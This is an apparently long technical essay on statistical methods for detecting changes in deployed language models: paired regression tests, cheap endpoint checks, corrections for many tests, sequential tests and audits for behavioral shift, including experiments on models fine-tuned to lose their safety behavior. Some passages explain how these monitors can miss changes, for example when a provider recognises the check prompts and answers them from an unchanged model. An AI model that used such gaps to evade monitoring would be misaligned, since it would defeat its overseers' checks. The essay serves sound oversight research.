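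The flip rate of 10% is realistic for the question-and-answer benchmarks that Kübler and colleagues used, but probably too low for coding agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, scaffold and settings ten times each on the same 500 coding tasks. An unchanged agent's score had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 points across runs, with a median of 1.5. If the noise is independent from task to task, a standard deviation of σ implies a flip rate of 2Nσ² between two runs, which is 5% to 32% here, and 22.5% at the median.

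| Comparison | Tasks needed to detect a three-point fall |
|---|---|
| Paired, 5% of tasks flip | 340 |
| Paired, 10% flip | 690 |
| Paired, 22.5% flip | 1,550 |
| Paired, 32% flip | 2,200 |
| Unpaired, 50% accuracy | 3,400 for each version |

Pairing also helps less when the two systems are very different, because they disagree on more tasks. In 40 comparisons among five small open models, Kotawala (2026, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*) found that pairing typically cut the number of questions needed by a factor of 2.15. He also warns that three of five common sample-size calculators give half the right number if the user simply multiplies the result by one minus the correlation between the two models' scores.

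Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. In the experiments of Bjarnason and colleagues, setting it to zero did not eliminate the noise, because small numerical differences in the servers still made runs diverge. Setting the temperature to zero also changed what they were measuring. One agent solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

### Several benchmarks, one decision

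A developer usually has several benchmarks and has to decide once whether to ship. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine the results:

- The pooled test adds up the losses and gains from all the benchmarks and treats them as one large benchmark.
- The largest-drop test calculates (b − c)/√(b + c) for each benchmark and takes the highest value. Simulated coin tosses show how high the maximum would go by chance.
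- Fisher's method takes the p-value from each benchmark and adds up −2 ln p. With T benchmarks and no real change, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with 2T degrees of freedom.

In their simulations, the pooled test was best when every benchmark got slightly worse, and the largest-drop test was best when only one did, with Fisher's method in between. The regression from Anthropic's system prompt looks like a case for the largest-drop test, because the 3% fall appeared on one evaluation. Suppose there are ten evaluations, each with 690 tasks and a flip rate of 10%, and one of them falls by three points. The pooled fall is 0.3 points, which the pooled test would flag about 20% of the time. The largest-drop test would flag the regression about half the time. Testing the affected evaluation alone would flag it about 80% of the time, but that requires knowing in advance which evaluation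 to test.

Kübler and colleagues tried the three tests on open models from Meta and Mistral, using six benchmarks with a total of 25,282 questions. They began with four changes that in theory should not change a model's answers: a plain rerun, different serving software, one processor instead of eight, and an older type of processor. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers still flipped between right and wrong, but the flips were about equal in both directions, and none of the tests raised an alarm.

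They then tested compressed models, which store their numbers less precisely. The tests flagged every version with four-bit weights, including one whose score fell by 39 points, probably because of a bug in the serving software. One compressed version of an eight-billion-parameter model lost 1,241 answers and gained 1,042, a fall of 0.79 points that chance would produce about twice in 100,000 tries. Another version of the same model flipped nearly as many answers but lost 1,095 and gained 1,106, so it was no worse. An earlier proposal to treat a flip rate of 5% as a warning would have flagged both. Pooling can miss a drop on one set of questions. A third version lost 17 answers and gained only four on a set of hard science questions, which the pooled test missed (p = 21%) and the other two tests caught (p ≈ 1.3% and 1.4%).

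The smallest overall fall that the pooled test flagged was 0.29 points, on a 70-billion-parameter model that lost 453 correct answers and gained 395. Kübler and colleagues seem to overstate this result when they conclude that their tests can confidently detect a fall of 0.3%. The pooled p-value was 2.5%, and their rule raises an alarm if any of three tests gives a p-value below 5%, so its false alarm rate could be as high as 15%. Splitting the 5% equally among the three tests would lower the limit to 1.7%, and the pooled test would not have flagged this fall. Even at the 5% limit, a pooled test of this size would detect a real fall of 0.29 points only about 64% of the time.

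### Turning the test round

A tester looking for gains counts the tasks gained instead of the tasks lost. Detecting a three-point gain takes the same 690 tasks at a flip rate of 10%. For a dangerous ability, 80% power may be too low, and 95% power takes about 1,200 tasks.

Small probes can work well when the old version solves almost none of the tasks. Suppose the new version gains nine of 200 hard tasks and loses one. If gains and losses were equally likely, the probability of nine or more gains in ten changes would be 1.1%, so this four-point gain is significant at the 5% level. The fewest changes that can trigger an alarm at that level are five, all in the same direction, which have a probability of 1/32, or 3.1%, while four would have a probability of 6.3%.

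A tester looking for gains should remove only the questions that the model always gets right, because a new ability would show on those it always gets wrong today. To detect losses, Kübler and colleagues recommend removing both kinds, because questions that are unlikely to flip take compute but add no evidence. On a benchmark of 12,032 questions, they ran the original model ten times and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. Dropping those left little more than half the questions but kept 86% to 89% of the flips in two later comparisons.

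### Related tasks and repeated attempts

The sample sizes above assume that tasks are independent, but a single change in the model's behavior may affect all ten tasks drawn from the same software project. Miller measured the effect of such overlap on a mathematics benchmark with 250 questions, each in ten languages. Accounting for the repetition made the standard error 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 items carried about as much information as 700 unrelated ones. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the same correction tripled the standard error.

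Kotawala uses the standard correction, which multiplies the number of tasks needed by

1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the average number of tasks in a group and r is the correlation, within a group, between the task-by-task differences of the two systems. If a coding probe has ten tasks from each project and r is 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and the 690 tasks become about 1,300. In most of Kotawala's comparisons on a large benchmark with 14 subjects the factor was small. But two neighbouring models on the leaderboard differed mainly in certain subjects, and for them the number of questions needed jumped from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

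Repeated attempts at the same task are an extreme case of related tasks. Suppose a new version loses eight tasks and gains four. Chance alone would produce a net loss at least this large 19% of the time. If the tester runs everything ten times, gets identical results and counts every run separately, there are 80 losses and 40 gains, and the probability appears to fall to 0.02%, although the extra runs added no new information. To avoid this, Kübler and colleagues average the attempts at each task, then randomly swap the two versions' averages, task by task, to see how large a difference chance produces. Kaplan, who asks each question in several wordings, resamples whole questions for the same reason.

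When the results do vary between runs, repeats are useful. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise in a model's answers, which averaging over runs removes, from the noise in the choice of questions, which remains. In comparisons of two models on the same questions, the noise in the answers is usually larger. On a coding benchmark of 164 problems, the smallest significant difference between two typical models is 11 points without pairing their results by question or averaging over runs. Either technique alone reduces it to 8 points, and both together to between 2 and 4.

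Enough attempts at 50 fixed tasks can establish that the system now does worse on those tasks. An alarm meant to signal a decline in programming ability generally needs more evidence, because the change might hurt only a few kinds of task that are overrepresented in the probe.

### Tasks that never touch the change

These methods help measure a change only if the tasks trigger it. The March 26 bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and automated benchmarks normally run each task without a break. The old and new versions behave identically on such a benchmark, so the test's power equals its false alarm rate of 5%, whether the benchmark has 50 tasks or 50,000.

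Having only a few tasks that can trigger the bug isn't much better than having none. Suppose 2% of the tasks include a long pause, and the bug lowers the success rate on those tasks by 20 points. The overall score falls by 0.4 points, and detecting that fall with 80% power would take about 39,000 tasks at a flip rate of 10%. On a separate probe made up entirely of paused sessions, the score would fall by the full 20 points, and about 50 tasks would be enough to detect it, even at a flip rate of 30%.

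The test environment also has to match the product. Repeating a test on an internal build gives a more precise result for that build, but it won't reveal a bug that another experiment hides there. Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code. It has also promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and to use a longer trial and a gradual rollout for changes that might make the product less capable.

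A gradual rollout could help most with faults that nobody has thought to test for. While only some users have the new version, Anthropic can compare them with users of the old one over the same days, and ordinary use will include stale sessions. To make this comparison, Anthropic needs a measure of quality in everyday work that is less noisy than the complaints it was reading in early March.

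## Hourly checks of 189 model endpoints, and corrections for many tests

Customers can't observe a rollout directly. They see only an endpoint, the online address where a provider serves a named model to other people's software, and benchmarking every endpoint costs too much. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint. It detects changes in a model's output but doesn't measure the model's abilities. Its low cost makes it possible to check hundreds of endpoints every hour, but with that many checks, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms.

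### What one token can show

Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest ones, called log probabilities. These vary slightly between identical requests, because servers process requests in batches of changing size and on different machines. A tester therefore has to compare averages:

1. Send the same prompt N times in each of two periods, asking for a single token of output, and record the log probabilities.
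2. Average each token's log probability within each period.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token. The mean of these differences is the test statistic, S.
4. Shuffle all 2N replies into two random groups many times and recalculate S. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an S at least as large as the real one.

The prompt can be the single letter "x". A change to a model usually affects all its weights at once, so almost any prompt will reveal the change.

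To measure the method's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it for one to 512 steps, deleting some of its weights, or adding random noise to them. They applied TinyChange to five open models and compared their one-token check with two others, one using 100 algebra questions and one comparing longer samples of text. They scored each method by the chance that a changed model gives a larger statistic than an unchanged one. The one-token check scored 0.915, the algebra questions 0.878 and the text comparison 0.670. The first two scores have overlapping margins of error, so those methods differ more clearly in cost. Hourly checks with the algebra questions would cost $332 a year.

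The one-token check also reliably detected the deletion of 0.1% of a model's weights, while the algebra questions became reliable only when about 6% were deleted. So the check can flag changes too small to show up in a test of ability.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

The team then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. For each endpoint, they compared the latest 24 replies with the 24 before them. They flagged a change when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running average over 100 checks. An S of 1.0 means token probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so this rule is far less sensitive than the laboratory test.

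The hourly checks flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and no provider confirmed any of them. The team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Two of the changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, which is hard to explain by chance. Another, at Chutes, was probably superficial because the tokens' text changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a change in the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens.

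The rule rarely detects slow drift because its running baseline moves with the data. Suppose the log probabilities shift by 3.0 on average. If they shift all at once, S rises as changed replies fill the newer window. It passes 1.0 after about eight hours, peaks after 24 and is back near zero after 48. If the same shift is spread evenly over ten days, neighbouring days differ by only 0.3 and S never gets near 1.0. The drift also raises the running average, which makes the other condition harder to meet.

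A fixed baseline avoids this problem. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) compare each new sample of text with the first one and reset the baseline only when the accumulated evidence passes a limit. In their trials, a small change in temperature took 18 samples to detect, while larger changes showed up in the next sample. In December 2025, the provider Parasail confirmed the cause of one of their alarms in live monitoring. It had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed, so the alarm had detected a real change even though the model was the same.

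### Checking the text alone

Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a method that doesn't need them. At temperature zero, a model should always choose its most probable token, so most prompts give the same answer even after a small change to the model. The exceptions are border inputs, prompts for which the two most probable tokens are almost exactly tied. The answers to these prompts vary from one request to the next, and a tiny change to the model can break the tie.

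To find border inputs, the tester sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. The tester then samples each of five border inputs 50 times as a reference and three times at every later check. On TinyChange, this method was nearly as accurate as using log probabilities, and hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. The search found at least one border input on 78% of 131 inexpensive endpoints.

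With only three samples, two perfectly tied tokens will give three matching results a quarter of the time, which looks just like a broken tie. All five prompts would do this together about once in a thousand checks. In live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues therefore counted a change only if the new pattern lasted at least four days. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these, recording that on January 29 the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one.

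### Hundreds of thousands of chances to be wrong

The team checked 189 endpoints hourly over four months, but did not track every endpoint for the whole period. Their total of 42.8 endpoint-years comes to about 375,000 checks. A false alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce about 375 false alarms, ten times the number of changes they reported. Neighbouring checks share 47 of their 48 replies, so the false alarms would come in clusters.

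How well the limit of 12 standard deviations prevents this depends on how often S takes extreme values on a real endpoint, which nobody knows. If S followed a normal distribution, an unchanged endpoint would essentially never cross the limit. Without any assumption about the distribution, the false alarm rate is only guaranteed to be at most 1/(1 + 12²), or one in 145, which would allow about 2,600 false alarms. The real number is probably far smaller. Running the same rule for months on a model known to be unchanged would give a better estimate.

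The oldest remedy limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false alarm in a set of tests. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the allowed error α by the number of tests, m. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare many features of a model's writing at once, and raises an alarm if any feature's p-value falls below the corrected limit. For 375,000 checks and a 5% family-wise rate, each p-value would have to be below about one in 7.5 million. The one-token test with ten replies per period cannot reach that limit, because its smallest possible p-value is about one in 92,000. Twenty replies can be split into two groups of ten in only 184,756 ways, and swapping the groups leaves S unchanged.

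Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, improved on Bonferroni. The tester sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and flags everything Bonferroni would flag, and sometimes more.

### Ten abilities, four answers

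Suppose a tester runs ten capability probes on an updated model and calculates a p-value for a gain on each. The numbers below are invented, and α is 5%.

| Probe | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| Writing exploits | 0.0053 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| Reverse engineering | 0.009 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| Network intrusion | 0.021 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
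| Fixing bugs | 0.024 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| Data analysis | 0.041 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| Laboratory planning | 0.12 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| Mathematics | 0.31 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| Persuasion | 0.55 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| Translation | 0.83 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Without a correction, the tester would flag six gains. Bonferroni's correction sets a limit of 0.005 for every probe, so it flags only the first. Holm's method also flags exploit writing, then stops at reverse engineering without flagging it.

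The last column comes from *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995). Benjamini and Hochberg argued that one mistake among many correct findings often does little harm, and that a tester could instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of raised alarms that are false. Their method compares the i-th smallest p-value with (i/m)q, where q is the allowed rate. The tester finds the largest p-value within its limit and flags it and all smaller ones. Here the largest is 0.024, for bug fixing, so the method flags five gains, including network intrusion, even though its p-value is above its own limit.

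The 5% is an average over many such lists, counting a list with no alarms as zero, so it doesn't mean that each alarm has a 95% chance of being right. If no ability has changed, every alarm is false, and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. The method is most lenient when many abilities have risen together. If one dangerous ability rises alone and the other nine p-values are unremarkable, its p-value has to meet the same limit of 0.005 as under Bonferroni.

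### Related abilities

The first four probes in the table measure skills used in hacking, and all ten run on the same servers, so their errors are probably related. The Bonferroni and Holm guarantees hold however the errors are related, but both corrections may be stricter than necessary.

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, extended it to a form of positive dependence that includes normally distributed scores whose errors are never negatively correlated. A server fault that lowers every score would normally meet this condition. Two probes that compete for the same quota of requests might not, since one could score higher when the other scores lower. For such cases, Benjamini and Yekutieli divide q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 2.93 for ten tests.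 With that correction, only the first gain in the table passes, one fewer than with Holm's method.

Even where the guarantee holds, a programme with related errors and an average false discovery rate of 5% could go many months without a false alarm and then have a month in which every alarm is false.

### When nobody knows how many tests there will be

All these methods need the full list of p-values, or at least its length. A monitoring programme has neither, because it has to decide whether to raise an alarm this month before it runs next month's tests. The simplest solution is alpha-spending, in which the tester gives each test in an endless series a share of the 5%, with the shares totalling at most 5%. If each share is inversely proportional to the square of the test's number, the first test gets 3.0% and the twelfth 0.02%. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis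 testing*, simulated 1,000 tests in a row and found that alpha-spending detected fewer than a fifth of the real effects. With uncorrected testing, 65% of the alarms were false on average when only 1% of the tests had a real effect to find.

Alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine proposed in 2008, lets the tester regain some of the budget. Each test uses a little of it, and each alarm adds to it, because when there are more alarms, more of them can be false without raising the proportion that are false. Suppose the budget starts at 0.05 and each test uses 0.01. Five tests without an alarm would use it up. An alarm on the first test would restore the 0.01 and add 0.05, bringing the budget to 0.10.

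LORD, a later method, spreads each reward over future tests on a fixed schedule. In its improved version, the limit for test t is

α_t = w₀γ_t + (α − w₀)γ_{t−τ₁} + α(γ_{t−τ₂} + γ_{t−τ₃} + …),

where w₀ is the starting budget, τ₁, τ₂ and so on are the numbers of the earlier tests that raised alarms, and the γs are decreasing shares that add up to one. Take α = 5%, w₀ = 2.5% and the same shares as in the alpha-spending example. The limit is 1.5% for the first test and, if there are no alarms, 0.03% for the seventh. If the sixth test raises an alarm, the seventh gets 1.55% instead.

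*SAFFRON* (2018) introduced a method that also estimates how much of the budget goes to tests with no real effect. A test whose p-value is below a chosen cutoff, usually 0.5, uses none of the budget. In simulations by Robertson and colleagues, SAFFRON detected more real effects than LORD when over 5% of the tests had one.

LORD and SAFFRON limit the false discovery rate at every point in the series if the tests are independent. The original alpha-investing method limits a similar quantity, the expected number of false alarms divided by the expected number of alarms. Aaron Fisher (2021), in *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON*, showed that all three methods also limit the false discovery rate itself when the tests are positively dependent, if the dependence is local. A tester who runs ten related probes every month could satisfy the local condition by setting each month's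 thresholds from earlier months only, provided that errors are independent from month to month. Comparing each month's results with the same stored baseline breaks that condition, because a chance error in the baseline affects every later comparison.

These methods also conflict with control charts. A CUSUM with an average of 740 days between false alarms will eventually raise one even if nothing changes. Anyone who stops at that first alarm then has a false discovery rate of 100%, however long it took, as Dandapanthula and Ramdas point out in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025). They propose limiting the error rate divided by the expected monitoring time. A tester who expects to monitor a model for 24 months and accepts a 20% error rate would set the limit at 0.20/24, or 0.83% a month. An unchanged system would then run for an average of at least 120 months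 before a false alarm.

### Which error to limit for a dangerous ability

Online methods work well for a company that runs thousands of product experiments and regularly finds improvements, but poorly for monitoring for rare dangers, because each month without an alarm makes the next limit stricter. After 24 tests without an alarm, the LORD limit in the example is 0.0024%. At that limit, the 690-task paired test would have about a 6% chance of detecting a three-point gain, compared with 80% at the 5% level. The recommended schedule for LORD tightens more slowly, but every such schedule tends towards zero. Another problem is that an alarm about a harmless ability would loosen the limit for a dangerous one.

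A fixed limit avoids this, but the tester still has to choose it. Suppose the tester runs ten such probes every month, or 120 tests a year, and two of the tests coincide with a real three-point gain.

| Limit for each test | False alarms a year | Chance of catching each gain | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, no correction | 5.9 | 80% | 79% |
| 0.5%, Bonferroni for each month | 0.6 | 47% | 39% |
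| 0.042%, Bonferroni for the year | 0.05 | 20% | 11% |

The strictest limit misses four in five real gains, and 11% of its alarms are still false. Meeting the usual 5% false discovery rate would therefore require an even stricter limit. For dangerous abilities, it is better to accept some false alarms, but when real gains are rare, the acceptable share of false alarms among all alarms may have to be well over half.

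That is tolerable if an alarm only starts a larger test. Suppose the tester keeps the 5% limit and repeats each flagged probe on 2,000 fresh tasks with a limit of 1%. About 78% of the gains pass both tests, and false alarms fall to about one every 17 years. The whole programme takes about 98,000 task comparisons a year, while a single round of tests with similar error rates would take about 225,000. Benjamini and Hochberg similarly argued that researchers screening for promising leads should limit false discoveries, because too many would overburden the confirmatory stage.

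The false non-discovery rate can be low even when a testing programme misses every gain. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) describes this rate as the expected share of changed cases among those that have raised no alarm. If the programme above missed both gains and raised no alarms, that share would be only 2 in 120, or 1.7%. A more useful target for limiting missed gains is the chance of catching the smallest gain of concern, worked out separately for each ability. The tester can then set the number of false alarms by how many follow-up tests the staff can handle.

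### A cheap check that starts an expensive test

Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their hourly check to decide when to investigate more thoroughly. They found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, so a tester who ran ten probes after each alarm would run about nine a year instead of 120, and each probe could include more tasks. The tester would also need a smaller correction, because dividing the 5% among the ten probes after an alarm gives a limit of 0.5% for each, compared with 0.042% for each of 120 tests. The probes use new data, so the alarm that started them doesn't bias their results.

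The saving depends on a stable endpoint. Leshin and colleagues found that DeepInfra's endpoint for one model changed so often in November 2025 that nearly every sample triggered an alarm, while the developer's own endpoint for the same model triggered none. The trigger would start expensive tests almost constantly on an endpoint like DeepInfra's.

An alarm also doesn't show whether ability rose or fell, because S measures the size of a difference but not its direction. New hardware can produce a difference even when the model hasn't changed, as happened at Parasail. An alarm is therefore a reason to run a capability test, but it can't replace one.

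A check that raises no alarm is harder to interpret. The endpoint check sends only an "x" directly to the model, so it doesn't test the customer's scaffold. If a customer builds a much better scaffold around an unchanged model, the system may gain a dangerous ability without any change in the log probabilities. A check of the underlying model would also have missed losses of ability such as the three Claude Code regressions.

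Intermittent faults can also go undetected. Anthropic's worst server bug of 2025 affected 16% of requests at its peak. Even if it had stayed at that level for a whole day, the day's average log probabilities would have moved by only 16% of the difference between good and faulty replies. S would have exceeded 1.0 only if token probabilities in the faulty replies had differed from those in good replies by a factor of about 500. A provider could also recognise the one-letter requests as easily as Marginlab's fixed tasks and answer them from an unchanged copy of the model.

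Requiring a trigger before every capability test therefore adds a second way to miss a gain. Suppose the check detects 90% of the model changes that bring a dangerous gain, and the capability tests that follow catch 80% of those gains, so that together they catch 72%. If half of all dangerous gains come from new scaffolds on unchanged models, the figure drops to 36%. A tester can recover much of the loss by also testing whenever a significant new scaffold appears, and by running some tests on a fixed schedule to catch unnoticed changes.

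## An audit that may be checked after every batch

Every attempt in a capability test costs money, so a tester wants to stop as soon as the result is clear. Suppose the tester plans to run 500 tasks in ten batches of 50. After each batch, the tester calculates a p-value from all the results so far and raises an alarm if it is below 5%. If the model's capability has not changed, the chance of a false alarm in at least one of the ten checks is about 19%.

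Statisticians call this optional stopping. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that five looks at the same growing set of data give a false alarm rate of 14%, twenty give 25% and fifty give 32%. The rate rises more slowly than it would for separate tests, because each look shares most of its data with the one before, but it never stops rising. The gap between the score and the baseline, measured in standard errors, keeps fluctuating and eventually crosses any fixed limit. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who watches a p-value continuously is certain to reject a true hypothesis in the end.

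In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested a common way of monitoring AI products, which repeats a test at the 5% significance level on a rolling window of scores each time a new score arrives. This method raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 reported detections came before the change.

### Wald's test

Abraham Wald developed a solution during the Second World War, when the American military wanted to inspect supplies with fewer trials, and published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). His sequential probability ratio test compares two definite possibilities. Say that a system has solved 20% of the tasks in some dangerous field, and that the tester wants to know whether it now solves 35%. The test keeps a running ratio, which starts at 1. After each attempt at a new task, the tester multiplies it by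 the probability of the result at 35% divided by its probability at 20%:

- 0.35/0.20 = 1.75 if the system solves the task;
- 0.65/0.80 = 0.8125 if it fails.

Testing ends with an alarm when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, and without one when it falls to β/(1 − α), where α is the accepted chance of a false alarm and β is the accepted chance of a missed gain. For α = 5% and β = 20%, the limits are 16 and 0.21. By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 31 attempts on average if the system has improved and 25 if it hasn't, while a fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 50. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with these error rates has a lower average in either case.

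Wald's test requires the exact probabilities of the results both if the model has changed and if it hasn't. These are easy enough to calculate for passes and failures against a known baseline, but much harder for scores such as the toxicity of a model's answers, because nobody knows their distribution before or after a change. The test also stops permanently once the likelihood ratio reaches the lower limit, whereas a monitoring programme has to continue.

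### Spending the error in a clinical trial

Medical researchers often can't evaluate patients one at a time, but they don't want to wait until the end of a trial to learn that a drug works or does harm. Group sequential designs allow a few planned looks. Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977 that every look should have the same limit. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed two years later that early looks should be very strict, which leaves the last one close to an ordinary test. For five equally spaced looks and an overall false alarm rate of 5%, the p-value has to fall below these limits:

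| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.84% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 4.1% |

A Bonferroni correction would set every limit at 1%, which is stricter than necessary because the checks share data. To keep 80% power, Pocock's design needs a maximum sample about 23% larger than a test with a single check. The O'Brien–Fleming design needs only 3% more, but it rarely stops early.

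Both designs fix the looks in advance. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets relaxed this with alpha spending. The researchers choose a curve that shows how much of the 5% they may have used by the time a given fraction of the data is in. At each look they calculate the limit that uses up exactly the newly available share, allowing for the overlap with earlier looks. They can then look when they like, provided that the results so far don't influence the timing. (The alpha-spending for endless series of tests, described earlier, divides the error among separate experiments instead of looks at one.)

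The curve still requires a planned total amount of data, which a deployed model does not have. An error allowance of 5% or 10% can be divided among infinitely many looks, but the resulting limits can be too wide to be useful. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, tried looking after every 25 results and giving each look half the allowance of the one before, and the margin of error stopped shrinking. At their settings (a 60% success rate and a total allowance of 10%), the margin works out at between 11 and 12 percentage points after ten looks and still over 11 after forty. Shares inversely proportional to the square of the look's number give a smaller margin, about six points after forty looks, but the method in the next section gave tighter limits than either.

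### A bet against the unchanged system

Wald's ratio can also be read as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with 1 and bets, at fair odds, that the system has improved. If the success rate is still 20%, the expected result of each bet is

0.20 × 1.75 + 0.80 × 0.8125 = 1,

so there is no profit to be made, whatever rule the gambler uses to stop. A rate below 20% makes the bets unfavourable. Any quantity that starts at 1, never goes negative and has an expected value of at most 1 at every possible stopping point, as long as nothing has changed, is an e-process.

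The French mathematician Jean Ville published the key result in 1939. If W_t is the gambler's wealth after t attempts, then with no change

P(W_t ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

Suppose the gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and stops on reaching 1/α. If the probability of reaching it were above α, the expected wealth at stopping would be more than α × 1/α = 1, which is impossible in a fair game. An alarm at a wealth of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, even if the tester checks after each attempt for years.

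The price is modest. At a true success rate of 35%, the logarithm of wealth grows on average by

0.35 ln 1.75 + 0.65 ln 0.8125 = 0.0609

per attempt, and ln 20 is 3.00, so the alarm takes about 49 attempts. (Wealth usually overshoots 20 a little on the last success, which adds a few more.) The bet on 35% also works for other gains, but not equally well:

| True success rate | Average attempts before the alarm |
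|---|---|
| 50% | 17 |
| 40% | 30 |
| 35% | 49 |
| 30% | 133 |
| 27% or less | no reliable alarm |

At 27%, gains and losses balance, so wealth does not tend to grow and this bet may miss a seven-point rise altogether. A tester who cares about such a rise can split the money equally between bets on 35% and 25%. The combined wealth is still an e-process. A rise to 27% now raises an alarm after about 280 attempts, and the split delays the alarm for a rise to 35% by at most 11 attempts.

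E-processes also let the tester choose the next task based on earlier results. Zhou and colleagues use this for audits in which people search for weak spots with as few as 10 to 50 cases. They test the claim that no sizeable group of inputs has a success rate below some minimum, and they sometimes refuted it with only 20 observations. A finding of no weak spots depends on how good the auditor is at searching. Someone looking for a dangerous ability could search in the same way for kinds of task that the system has become good at.

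### Richter's audit

The bets above need only a known success rate, but many behaviors can't be recorded as a pass or a failure. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) builds an e-process for any behavior that software can score from 0 to 1. An auditor has access to the current model and a baseline model, perhaps one certified by a regulator. The hypothesis of no important change is that the distance between the models' score distributions is at most a tolerance, ε, and the alternative is that it is larger.

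The audit goes as follows:

1. Send the same new prompts to both models and score the answers. Call the baseline's score b and the current model's score b′.
2. Feed both scores to a small neural network, φ, trained on earlier batches to give higher values to scores typical of the baseline.
3. Calculate (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/e^ε for each prompt. The product over the batch is the betting score.
4. Multiply the wealth, which starts at 1, by the betting score, and raise an alarm if it reaches 1/α.
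5. Otherwise, retrain the network with the new batch included and continue.

If the two models behave alike, there is no difference for the network to learn, so its bets gain nothing on average. The network may train only on earlier batches, because one trained on the scores it bets on could win by memorising them. The distance in the hypothesis is the largest average difference, φ(b) − φ(b′), that any permitted network could find. If this distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε, so Ville's inequality still applies.

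The tolerance ε reduces the wealth with every bet. At ε = 0.0038, the smallest positive value in the experiments, it divides the wealth by about 45 over 1,000 prompts. The network's bets have to make up more than this loss before the audit can raise an alarm.

### Toxicity and translation

Richter and colleagues tried the strictest form of the test, with ε = 0, on three open models of seven or eight billion parameters: Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma. They trained each model on unsafe answers to remove its safety behavior, and saved ten versions along the way. Google's Perspective API scored the toxicity of the models' answers. They audited each altered version 48 times, with α at 5% and up to 2,000 prompts per audit. The test detected even the versions of Llama 3 closest to the original almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer prompts to detect versions that had changed more.

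To measure false alarms, they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds and up to 4,000 prompts. In 24 audits of each model, there was one false alarm for Llama 3 (4.2%) and none for Gemma or Mistral. A conventional test, repeated after every batch of 25, raised two for Llama 3, two for Gemma and none for Mistral. The audit raised fewer false alarms, as expected, but one against four is weak evidence. Even a model with none in 24 audits could have a true rate of up to 12%, so confidence in the 5% limit has to come from the proof.

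An audit with no tolerance will eventually raise an alarm about any difference, however harmless. Richter and colleagues chose the 0.0038 tolerance for toxicity by measuring how far Llama 3 moved when they changed only its sampling settings, such as temperature. Their highest tolerance, 0.076, was the distance between Llama 3 and a version trained to refuse less. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of unrelated tasks, such as turning code into text, and ran 24 audits of up to 4,000 prompts for each version and tolerance. At the low tolerances, the audit flagged all five versions every time. Detection fell as the tolerance approached a version's actual distance from the original, as it should.

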